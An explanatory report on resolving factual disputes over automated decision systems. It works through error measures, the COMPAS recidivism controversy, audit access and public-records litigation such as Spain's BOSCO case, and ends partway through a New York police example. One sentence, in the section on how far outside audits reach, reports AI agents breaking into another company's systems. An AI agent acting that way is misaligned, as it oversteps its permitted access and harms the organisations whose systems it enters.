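# Settling factual disputes between AI deployers and independent investigators

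## What the disputes are about and when one counts as settled

Public bodies and companies use automated systems to flag suspicious benefit claims, match faces, rank posts and set credit limits. The organisation running such a system usually has a figure for how well it works, but researchers, journalists and auditors who examine it from outside sometimes arrive at a different one. The two sides then disagree about facts, such as how often the system was right, whom it got wrong, or whether it stayed within the limits its operator announced. Whether anyone should run the system at all is a separate question, though people tend to argue about both at once.

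### Who holds what

The deployer is the organisation that runs a system and acts on its output, such as a police force, a ministry or a platform. Very often it bought the system from a vendor, the company that built it, though large platforms and AI developers tend to be both deployer and vendor. An independent investigator is a researcher, journalist, campaign group or auditor that neither the deployer nor the vendor controls.

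Auditors can be more or less independent of the company they audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes first-party audits, which a company does on its own products, from second-party audits by a contractual partner and third-party audits by ostensibly independent bodies. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an external auditor as one that has no contract with the organisation it examines. The "independent auditors" whom large platforms must hire under the EU's Digital Services Act are internal by that definition.

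The deployer holds most of the evidence, including logs of what went into the system, what came out and what staff did next. The vendor keeps the code, the trained model and its own test results, and may refuse to show them even to the deployer. Outcome records (arrests, judgments, hospital notes, repaid benefits) stay with the agency that made them, which is quite often the deployer. An investigator starts with public information. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, points out that outside audits do not reach a deployer's back-end systems. Data protection law partly solves this problem, because individuals can demand the data a company holds on them and pass it to researchers.

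The deployer or vendor normally also has the power to define what counts as an error. The company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter calculated its accuracy from the mistakes its police customers reported, while Chicago's inspector general counted how often an alert led officers to evidence of a gun crime. These two methods could give very different results for the same year of alerts, even if both calculations were done honestly.

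### Counting errors

Ground truth is the record of what actually happened, which people use to check a system's output. Suppose a welfare agency runs a fraud detector over 1,000 claims, and someone then investigates every claim properly.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the claim | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| System does not flag it | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

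Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. Most of the figures that deployers and their critics throw at each other come out of it:

- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing really occurs: 20 of 1,000, or 2 per cent.
- Precision is the share of the system's positive results that are correct: 16 of 65, or about 25 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the system wrongly marks as positive: 49 of 980, or 5 per cent.
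- The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the system misses: 4 of 20, or 20 per cent. The remaining 80 per cent is the detection rate.

So the agency can announce that its system is 95 per cent accurate, since 947 of the 1,000 results are correct. A newspaper can report that three out of four people the system flags are innocent. Both have read the table correctly. (A system that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate.)

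The base rate does most of the damage. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate, and

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* at 2 per cent, this gives the 25 per cent above. The same system has a precision of 80 per cent on a batch of claims in which 20 per cent are fraudulent. A vendor that tests on a sample rich in fraud and a city that counts its own cases can therefore disagree by a factor of three even if neither has made a mistake.

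The figures for a real system can be far apart. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe an audit that their organisation, Eticas, did in 2019 and 2020 of a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country. The model predicts removal from the family into a protection programme, which happens to roughly 3 children in 1,000. The headline figure was an "area under the curve" of 0.94, meaning that the model ranks a child who was later removed above one who was not 94 times in 100. That figure does not depend on the base rate, so it can look high however rare the event is. At the threshold that triggers an alert, the model caught 73 per cent of the removals.

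Galdon Clavell and Magaard report only the detection rate, but their figures also allow a rough guess at precision. If alerts go to the top 5 per cent of scores, the model flags about 50 of every 1,000 children, including about 2 of the 3 who will be removed, so its precision is around 4 per cent. That might be fine for deciding which families get a visit and an offer of help, but it would be a terrible basis for anything harsher.

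The same case shows that ground truth can be disputed too. The ministry's stated purpose was to find children whose rights were at risk, but the model's target was removal from the family, chosen from five candidates because the model could predict it best. A badly treated child whose case never reached the agency therefore counts in the data as a true negative, and the 73 per cent figure does not measure whether the model finds such children.

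Agencies can often fill in only half the table. An agency that investigates only the claims its system flags can complete the top row but not the bottom one. It can calculate precision, but not the false negative or false positive rate until somebody checks a random sample of the claims the system did not flag.

### How a dispute can end

A dispute is settled on the facts when both sides accept the answer, or when a body with authority and access to the evidence has ruled on it. Twitter accepted the answer in the dispute over its image-cropping tool. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that the company responded to complaints of bias by publishing the code and paying outsiders to look for biases, then acknowledged the problem and dropped the tool for most image previews. In Buenos Aires, the dispute over the city's fugitive-finding facial recognition system went to court. Galdon Clavell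 and Magaard report that court-ordered examinations in 2022 found that the city had run the system on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and that the court held the system unconstitutional. This settled whom the city had searched for, but establishing how often the software matched the wrong face would need separate evidence.

Many disputes end without a finding on who was right, because the deployer withdraws the system or pays a settlement, or because the investigators give up. The UK Home Office stopped using an algorithm that sorted visa applications after a legal challenge backed by the non-profit law firm Foxglove, before any court had ruled on whether the algorithm discriminated. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, abandoned its investigation of Instagram's algorithms after pressure from Meta, which owns Instagram.

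Withdrawing a system is poor evidence that it was faulty, because organisations also drop working systems when a contract runs out, a newer version arrives, or a minister wants to end bad press. Settlements are no better as evidence. Suppose a deployer thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of beating a €10 million claim and expects to spend €1 million on lawyers. Fighting the claim would cost it €3 million on average, so settling for any smaller sum makes financial sense even if it believes it is right. For much the same reasons, a system's continued use doesn't show that the deployer was right.

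Research on audits can blur the difference between having an effect and being correct. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, law firms and others, and counted policy changes, altered algorithms, fines and even media coverage as impact. Those outcomes are a sensible measure of whether audits change anything, but a poor measure of whether the auditors were correct, because only some of them involve anyone checking the auditors' claims. A fine that follows a reasoned decision on the evidence counts as a finding, but a negotiated penalty may not.

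Everything else is still disputed, including some cases where a thorough examination exists. When the child-welfare system was announced, Eticas publicly worried that it would work as a poverty detector, and its audit later concluded that it did. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never published it, and confidentiality terms stop Eticas from even naming the country. Readers have only a summary from an auditor that had already taken a position, and they have no way to check it.

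### Access, a standard and a venue

Turning a disagreement into a finding requires access to the evidence, a standard for judging it, and a venue, meaning someone entitled to decide. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), on the system that the student finance agency DUO used to select students for checks, lists similar obstacles that auditors usually face: restricted data, disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor, and uncertainty over which measure of fairness fits. Keeping the three requirements separate helps because more of one rarely makes up for the lack of another.

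How much access an investigator needs depends on the claim. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports simulated audits that varied the auditor's view into the model, the number of queries and the computing power. More queries and more computing power helped more than seeing inside the model in estimating the gap between its average predictions for two groups. Seeing inside was decisive for catching a developer that passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both results come from well over a thousand small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a commercial system. Still, an investigator can probably get far with data alone only if they trust the deployer's answers.

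Too little data can be worse than none, because it can mislead auditors. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, built a model that predicted reoffending and labelled Black people as future reoffenders about 7 percentage points more often than White people. They then gave simulated auditors random samples of the records. With 1,000 records, over 10 per cent of the samples pointed to bias against the wrong group; with 500 records, a quarter did. Summary tables worked much better. Confusion matrices for each group gave reliable results, even with random noise added to protect privacy, unless the sample was small or the noise was extreme. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such tables when it examined the tax administration's childcare benefit algorithm, and its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

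Zaccour and colleagues also blame poor access for much of the dispute over methods that follows outside audits. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, but it seems to support them only in part. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained individual records, with scores and outcomes, through a public records request. It compared false positive rates between Black and White defendants, while the company defended the tool by pointing to its precision in each group. More records would not have ended the argument, because somebody has to choose which measure counts. By the formula above, if two groups have different base rates, a system with the same detection rate and false positive rate for both will have different precision for each, and equalising the precision will make the error rates differ.

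Audits can be inconsistent even when the auditors have a contract and a legal mandate. Srba (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first audit reports under the Digital Services Act, covering YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found significant inconsistencies in the auditors' methods and conclusions. A written standard doesn't guarantee a good audit either. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), about software that weighs DNA evidence, argues that a loosely designed standard can lend credibility to audits that arguably comply with it but fail to do what the standard's creators wanted.

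The venue matters because a deployer can disagree with even a good audit. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes accountability as owed to a forum that can see what the deployer did, ask for justification and impose sanctions. A newspaper can ask for some justification, but a court or regulator can do all three if it takes the case. Occasionally the deployer's cooperation is enough. DUO gave outside auditors the data and documents they needed, the audits found a discriminatory effect, and the affected students got recourse.

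### How far outside audits reach

Cooperation like DUO's is uncommon. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard sell audits and want funders to require them, but published audits would still be rare unless their count were far too low. In one of their cases, Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, was refused access, and published its method instead.

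*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of the leading AI developers rest on public information and public products. Deeper access comes through private contracts, and the developers can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) said that access to proprietary models is voluntary. Access remained limited even after a serious incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

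Investigators who go ahead without permission take on legal risk. In the United States the familiar threats are the computer misuse statute, copyright law and the platforms' terms of service. The first has receded somewhat, since the Supreme Court narrowed the statute in 2021 and the Justice Department said a year later that it would not charge good-faith security research. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, argue that researchers have overlooked fraud law. Researchers use sock-puppet accounts to record what a platform shows its users, and these accounts deliberately misstate who is behind them. Xiao and colleagues noticed the problem while planning a test of online age checks that would have required them to submit false data. It is hard to say how often prosecutors would pursue such cases, but a university's lawyers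 may not want to take the risk. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would legally protect good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established practice.

Immigration law can also affect foreign researchers in the United States. In 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considered complicit in censoring Americans, and it has since used the policy against leaders of research organisations. Their association, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, sued. In July 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg held in *CITR v Rubio* (2026) that the policy probably violates the First Amendment, and suspended it while the case proceeds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a case page kept by lawyers for the plaintiffs, listed the suit as ongoing in late November, with a request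 to clarify the order pending.

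## Stating the disagreement so that evidence can decide it

Public disputes about these systems tend to start with words like "accurate", "biased" or "reliable", which are too vague to test against evidence. The welfare agency that says its fraud detector is 95 per cent accurate and the newspaper that says three-quarters of the detector's suspects are innocent could argue for years, because both are right. They need a question narrow enough that at least one of them could be wrong.

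### From two claims to one question

For the fraud detector, the question might be: "Of the claims that version 3 flagged between January and June, what share did an investigator find to be fraudulent after going through the whole file?" Writing it means settling six things:

- which version of the system, and at what threshold it raises a flag, because vendors update models and customers change settings
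- which period
- which population: everyone the system processed, or only people at a certain stage or in a certain place
- which measure, including what counts as ground truth (a conviction, an overpayment or an investigator's opinion)
- which denominator, meaning the group that the errors are a share of
- what result would prove each side wrong

The agency might commit to a figure of at least 50 per cent and the newspaper to one under 33 per cent. A result of 25 per cent would then refute the agency's claim, 60 would refute the newspaper's, and 40 would refute both. They should commit before anyone counts, because afterwards people can explain away almost any figure. Sometimes they will find that the same result would support both claims, so they never disagreed about the facts.

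The denominator causes the most confusion because ordinary wording tends to leave it unclear. "The system was wrong about 5 per cent of people" could mean 5 per cent of everyone it processed, everyone it flagged, or everyone who was innocent. London's Metropolitan Police and outside researchers gave very different error rates for live facial recognition because the police divided false matches by all faces scanned, while the researchers divided them by the number of matches.

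### Four kinds of disagreement

Most of these disagreements are about one of four things, and more data helps with some of them much more than others.

| What the parties disagree about | Example | Can more data settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | How many of the flagged claimants had committed fraud? | Usually, if the records are sound |
| The right measure | Should errors be a share of the people flagged or of the people who are innocent? | No, though data can show how much the choice matters |
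| The version or setting | Did the laboratory test the software that the police use? | Yes, once someone tests the right version in the right place |
| The cause | Does the software create the gap between two groups, or pass on a gap that was already there? | Only with a suitable comparison, such as an experiment |

A good way to tell whether a dispute comes from missing records is to ask whether the two sides would still disagree if they had every record. ShotSpotter and Chicago's inspector general probably would, because a complete list of alerts wouldn't settle whether an alert that leads officers to no evidence counts as a mistake. Complete records may not settle questions about cause either. If a gap between two groups remains after an analyst adjusts for age and criminal history, it may come from something that nobody recorded.

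### What ProPublica and Northpointe counted

The dispute over COMPAS involved all four kinds. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sells COMPAS. The tool's recidivism score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race is not an input. In May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues concluded in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for ProPublica, that the software was biased against Black defendants.

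The journalists had settled most of the six points above, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains their choices. They obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, had given 18,610 people in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 scored before trial, and searched court records for new offences up to 1 April 2016. Reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, a period they took from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk", since the guide said that both attract more interest from supervision agencies. After removing people without two years of follow-up (or so they thought), they had 7,214 defendants, including these:

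| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's case rested on the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 White defendants. It made the opposite mistake more often with White defendants, rating nearly half of those who did reoffend as low risk.

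Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. The company pointed to the ratings' precision, meaning that a higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both racial groups. ProPublica had published those precision figures itself, and neither side disputed the other's main numbers. Their claims concerned different rows of the same table, so proving one did not refute the other.

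ProPublica's wording made this harder to see. The table in *Machine Bias* labels the 45 per cent figure "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which many readers would take to be a share of the people labelled higher risk. That share was 37 per cent for Black defendants and 41 per cent for White defendants, so by that measure White defendants fared slightly worse. ProPublica made the same slip in its published defence of the story, where it wrote that 45 per cent of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified. In a law review analysis of the dispute, Hamilton (2019) lists the choice of classification error first among the strategies she identifies.

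### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of figures were mathematically related, using an identity that takes only a few lines to derive.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them reoffend. Write FNR for the false negative rate. The tool correctly flags the reoffenders it doesn't miss, which gives

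true positives = (1 − FNR) × *pN*.

Write PPV ("positive predictive value") for precision. If 60 per cent of flags are correct, there are 40 false ones for every 60 true ones. In general,

false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend. Substituting the two lines above, *N* cancels and leaves

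FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

This is the earlier formula for precision, rearranged. It contains nothing about crime or software, so it holds for a judge's hunches as well.

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups, whose reoffending rates are 50 and 40 per cent. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 43 per cent, for the first group and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 29 per cent, for the second. Since precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rates differ only because the first group reoffends more often.

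By the identity, lowering the first group's false positive rate to 29 per cent while keeping its precision at 0.6 would raise its false negative rate from 35 to about 57 per cent, so the tool would miss most of the reoffenders in that group. When two groups have different base rates and a tool is equally precise for both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both match across the groups unless it produces no false positives.

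The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much of the Broward gap comes from base rates. If both groups had the precision and false negative rate of the whole sample (61 and 37 per cent), their different base rates alone would produce false positive rates of about 42 and 26 per cent, a gap of 16 points. ProPublica found a gap of 21 points. The estimate depends on what one holds constant, but any tool of similar quality that Northpointe had designed for equal precision would probably have produced most of the gap.

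Other researchers independently reached the same conclusion. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four groups had found by late 2016 that no score could satisfy both sides. One group, led by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, had set out to fix the problem but proved that it had no solution. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, showed that the scores did mean much the same thing for White and Black defendants. Among those who scored 7, for example, 60 per cent of White and 61 per cent of Black defendants reoffended. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still presents both sides as right.

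### Objections to the test and the data

Northpointe's critics and defenders also argued about matters that evidence could settle. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a September 2016 rejoinder, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp called ProPublica's statistics faulty but said they were not advocating for COMPAS. They reanalysed 5,278 of the defendants using a standard from educational testing, under which a given score should predict the same outcome whatever a person's race. COMPAS met that standard, since adding race to a model that already included the COMPAS score did not significantly improve its predictions. The score also ranked reoffenders above others about equally well in each group, with an area under the curve of 0.69 for White and 0.70 for Black defendants.

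Flores and colleagues concluded that there was "no evidence of racial bias". This is correct for the kind of bias they tested, but their tables also show false positive rates of 42 per cent for Black defendants and 22 per cent for White defendants.

They also objected to the threshold, because ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories. Counting only high scores as positive, they got false positive rates of 14 and 5 per cent. ProPublica had tried this too, on a slightly different sample, and got 16 and 5. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* called the disparity at that threshold "starker". That is true of the ratio, since Black defendants who did not reoffend were then about three times as likely to get the label, up from twice as likely. But the difference shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11, so an opponent could just as fairly call the disparity milder.

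Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or similar supervision, but ProPublica had tested them on people awaiting trial. Broward County did give these scores to pretrial defendants, so ProPublica had the right population for a claim about what happened to people there. It had much weaker grounds for a general claim about COMPAS. A county that uses a tool outside its intended population should also explain why.

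*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found the most serious error in the data, which had gone unnoticed for three years, by plotting defendants' COMPAS screening dates. ProPublica's court records ended on 1 April 2016, so the two-year sample should have excluded everyone screened after 1 April 2014. ProPublica removed the people screened after that date who did not reoffend but kept 998 who did. Excluding those 998 lowers the overall base rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

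The correction does not change the false positive rates, since they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein removed none of those. The false negative rates hardly change either, because COMPAS had rated the 998 much like the other reoffenders. Precision falls from 63 to 55 per cent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 per cent for White defendants. ProPublica's mistake had therefore made the tool look better by inflating the figures that Northpointe relied on. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the mistake when they reanalysed the data. The precision gap between the groups grows from about 4 points to 6, which makes "about equal" a little harder to defend.

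### What was left after the arithmetic

Agreement on the identity did not end the argument, because it left open which errors matter most. ProPublica accepted that one would expect COMPAS to rate more Black defendants as higher risk, since as a group they were more likely to face rearrest, but said this was "not the whole story". A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, but a defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares more about the chance of being rated higher risk anyway, which was nearly twice as high for Black defendants.

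How much this matters depends on what the court does with the score. Chouldechova works out a simple case in which a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in punishment between the two groups is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a higher-risk rating meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants in the Broward data who did not reoffend would serve about six more days on average than White ones. If the rating led to an offer of drug treatment, the same gap might cause little concern.

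Courts could also read the scores differently. ProPublica reported that Chouldechova had reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and White defendants. Precision stayed at 59 per cent for White defendants and rose from 63 to 69 per cent for Black defendants. A higher-risk label would then mean something different depending on race, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues would say violates equal treatment. They preferred to change the consequences, for instance by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring.

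The other large problem was ground truth, because ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests as a proxy for crimes. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so Black people may be arrested more often than White people who commit the same offence, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note. This weakens Northpointe's defence in particular. If some Black defendants were rearrested for things police would have missed in a White neighbourhood, COMPAS could be equally precise about arrests for both groups and still be less precise about crimes for Black defendants. A survey of offending might help resolve this, but more arrest records wouldn't.

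Heavier policing can distort the inputs too. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a numerical example with ten yes-or-no risk factors and two groups that commit violence at the same rate, 3 per cent. Violent people have the risk factors at the same rates in both groups, but more of the non-violent people have them in the more heavily policed group. The same classifier's precision is 11 per cent in that group and above 50 per cent in the other. The numbers are invented, so they show that the effect can be large, not that it was large in Broward County.

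The dispute over what caused the racial gap in scores lasted longest. ProPublica had found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than White defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history. It had also adjusted for whether defendants later reoffended, to answer the objection about base rates. But COMPAS also uses factors such as education and employment, which ProPublica's model left out, so the remaining gap doesn't show that the formula itself penalises race. Northpointe kept the calculations secret, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought a full assessment was impossible without them.

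*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) examines cause by comparing how soon Black and White defendants with similar scores were rearrested. If a difference persists among people with the same score, something besides the score must contribute to it, perhaps policing or living conditions. The test is useful, but it cannot distinguish between those explanations without data on them.

The dispute changed little in practice. Northpointe had no comment on the research papers, and Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court mentioned the controversy in a 2016 ruling but still allowed courts to use COMPAS in sentencing.

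### The exchange before publication

Much of this could have come out earlier. Before an investigator publishes, the deployer and the vendor should see the findings and enough of the method to reproduce them, including definitions, thresholds, counts and preferably code. The investigator can withhold the names of confidential sources and other people's personal data. A general request for comment tends to bring a general answer, so it is better to ask specific questions with a deadline:

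- Is this the version and threshold you were using during this period?
- Which records are wrong, and what should they say?
- If you would measure this differently, what figure do you get, and what is it a share of?
- Would any of these corrections change the conclusion, and by how much?

Asking the third question would probably have led Northpointe to state its precision argument before *Machine Bias* appeared. Instead, the company sent a letter disputing the results and the claims based on them. The day before publication, it also gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but not the calculations, which left almost no time to test anything.

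Investigators should save dated copies of the data, manuals and public claims before they contact the deployer, which may change the system or its website once it knows about the investigation. ProPublica took its definition of reoffending and its choice of threshold from Northpointe's guide, and would have struggled to defend either without a copy. Investigators should also leave the raw files untouched and make every change in a script that someone else can run. Because many organisations delete logs on a schedule, they should ask the deployer in writing to keep them. ProPublica published its data and code, which allowed critics to challenge the work and Barenstein to find the error.

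A usable reply identifies a particular record, assumption or calculation that a third person could check. Northpointe's 37-page critique of ProPublica's published analysis made several such points, including that some time intervals in the survival analysis overlapped. ProPublica checked, found the problem in four of 10,985 cases, admitted the mistake and reported that it did not affect the results. The vendor was similarly precise after a 2018 journal article described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, it replied that most of those items measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score, a claim that anyone with a list of the model's inputs could confirm or refute.

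Some companies reply evasively, calling the findings "incomplete" or "erroneous" without giving details, much as the crime-prediction vendor PredPol did when the news site The Markup analysed its data. The objection may still be correct, since an investigator working from partial records may well have missed something, and companies sometimes have legal reasons for saying little. The investigator should ask once more which records are missing or wrong, offer to rerun the analysis with them, and publish both the request and the answer. If the company provides no details, its objection gives readers no reason to revise the figures, but the published method should still disclose any weakness the investigator already knows about.

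## Getting records from public bodies

A company can ignore an investigator's questions, but a public body usually has a legal duty to answer them. Under a freedom of information law, anyone can make a public records request, a legal demand for documents or data that a public body holds. The body can refuse only by citing an exemption, such as trade secrets or public security, and the requester can appeal. Investigators have used these laws to get test results, predictions and occasionally a working model, though getting them can take years.

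### What to ask for

It makes sense to start with contracts and purchase orders, because they name the product and the vendor and may say who owns the data. When the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wanted to know how the city's police predicted crime, it could cite purchase orders for software from the data company Palantir. The main request can then list each kind of record as a separate item, roughly from the easiest to get to the hardest:

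1. the specification, the user manual and any policy on how staff should use the output
2. test cases and their results, validation studies, audits and internal reviews
3. a list of the fields in the input data and the output logs, with an explanation of each
4. the logs themselves for a stated period, with the outcome of every case and the names removed
5. the source code and, for a machine-learning system, the trained model and its training data

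Listing the requested records separately helps because an agency with a good reason to withhold the code may have none to withhold the manual. The request should specify the version and dates for each item, for the reasons given in the previous section. It is also useful to request summary tables of the kind that Zaccour and colleagues tested as a fallback, since an agency that won't release individual records for privacy reasons may still release these.

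All of this belongs in the first letter, including whatever the agency is likely to refuse, because a court may decline to consider anything the requester adds later. That happened in both lawsuits described below.

Appeals usually go to a senior official or an information commissioner first and then to a court. Deadlines can be short. Some laws treat an agency's silence as a refusal, so the requester can appeal without waiting for an answer. In a good appeal, the requester addresses each record and each exemption separately, asks what harm would follow from releasing that record, and offers to accept redactions that would prevent it.

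### Seven years for the BOSCO code

BOSCO is a program that the Spanish government wrote to decide who gets the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. An electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO checks them against government databases and returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. BOSCO gives reasons only when it cannot complete the check, according to the Supreme Court's judgment in the case, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025).

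Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, suspected that the BOSCO software was turning away people who qualified. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, though the previous government had expected 2.5 million. It attributed the low uptake to a complicated procedure and poor information as well as the software. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* reports that over half a million applicants were rejected, but attributes only some of those rejections to BOSCO.

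On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry in charge for the program's technical specification, the results of tests against that specification, the source code in use, and anything else explaining how the program worked. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council in November. The ministry then argued that source code was not public information and that releasing even the specification would endanger national security.

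On 18 February 2019, the council rejected the security argument because the ministry had given almost no reasons for it. It ordered the release of everything except the code, which it considered protected by copyright. The ministry handed over a functional analysis, which set out what the program did and how, and a set of test cases, which listed the situations an applicant might be in and how the algorithm would respond to each.

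Civio reported two errors in 2019. BOSCO was refusing the discount to widows who were entitled to it, and it was asking large families for a consent that the regulations did not mention. Civio found these errors without the code. The functional analysis and the test cases would have been enough to find mistakes of this kind, since anyone can compare them with the regulations. Civio had also worked on the discount for several years, so applicants' experiences may have helped.

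The first court to hear the case, in December 2021, drew the opposite conclusion from the same two documents. It said they showed how the system worked and that it worked correctly, so the allegation of errors was unfounded. It added that if BOSCO lacked the data to decide, the applicant would be asked for documents and not refused. But a specification and a list of test cases describe what a program is meant to do, so they can reveal a mistake in the design but can't prove that the running program follows it.

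Civio lost again in April 2024, when the National Court dismissed its appeal. Both courts relied on two expert reports:

- The official in charge of information technology at the industry ministry, whose unit ran BOSCO, said that attackers could study the code to find unknown weaknesses. They might then read or alter records on income, disability and gender violence, try to get into other government databases, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
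- The National Cryptologic Centre, a government security agency, said that disclosing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe, and that the danger is greater if the application handles sensitive information.

Civio called these arguments bizarre. The first is somewhat more reasonable than that, since attackers do read source code to find weaknesses, but the official did not identify any weakness in BOSCO. Part of the report also covered flaws in operating systems and other bought-in products, whose code nobody had requested. The National Court pointed out that Civio could have submitted its own expert evidence.

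The Supreme Court heard the case in July 2025 and ruled for Civio in a judgment dated 11 September. It could not reopen the finding that disclosure carried some risk, because the appeal was on points of law. But it objected to what the lower courts had concluded from that finding. Spain's transparency law requires a court to weigh the likely harm against the public interest in the particular case, and neither court had done so.

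The Tribunal Supremo reasoned that the Cryptologic Centre's argument was too general because it applied to every program. If it were sufficient, no one could ever obtain source code from the state, and parliament had not created such an absolute exemption. The risks were also poorly described and confined to a narrow application, which the government's lawyers had called merely auxiliary. The code contained no personal data. Outside scrutiny could even improve security by exposing weaknesses early. The government had itself published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

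The court took copyright more seriously, and Civio conceded at the hearing that it applied. But the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to sell it, so the state had little commercial interest to protect. The judges suggested that a ban on redistribution or a promise of confidentiality could limit any harm, much as a protective order does when experts review code in a lawsuit, but their order required neither.

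Other considerations favored disclosure. BOSCO decided whether poor households got help without giving them reasons. A single mistake in it would affect everyone in the same situation, and Spain had no independent authority to check such programs. The court also held that the functional explanation was not enough, because only the code would allow an exact comparison with the regulations.

The judgment did not decide whether BOSCO applies the law correctly. Civio reported that it still did not have the code at the end of 2025, and made enforcing the ruling one of its goals for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, August 2026) describes a new Civio project to record which agencies are not complying with the precedent and what arguments they use.

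The following month, for example, Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reported that Galicia's regional government and transparency commission had refused to release the model of an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers. They said that publication would cost them their "return on investment" and cited unspecified security problems. Civio has challenged the refusal in the regional high court.

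### What the New York police could and could not withhold

On 14 June 2016, the Brennan Center asked the New York City Police Department (NYPD) for nine kinds of record on software that predicts where crime will happen, including emails with vendors, input data, predictions and any audits. The NYPD refused the whole request fifteen days later, saying disclosure would reveal investigative techniques. When the Brennan Center appealed, the NYPD refused again and also cited computer security, trade secrets, confidentiality and the protection of internal opinions.

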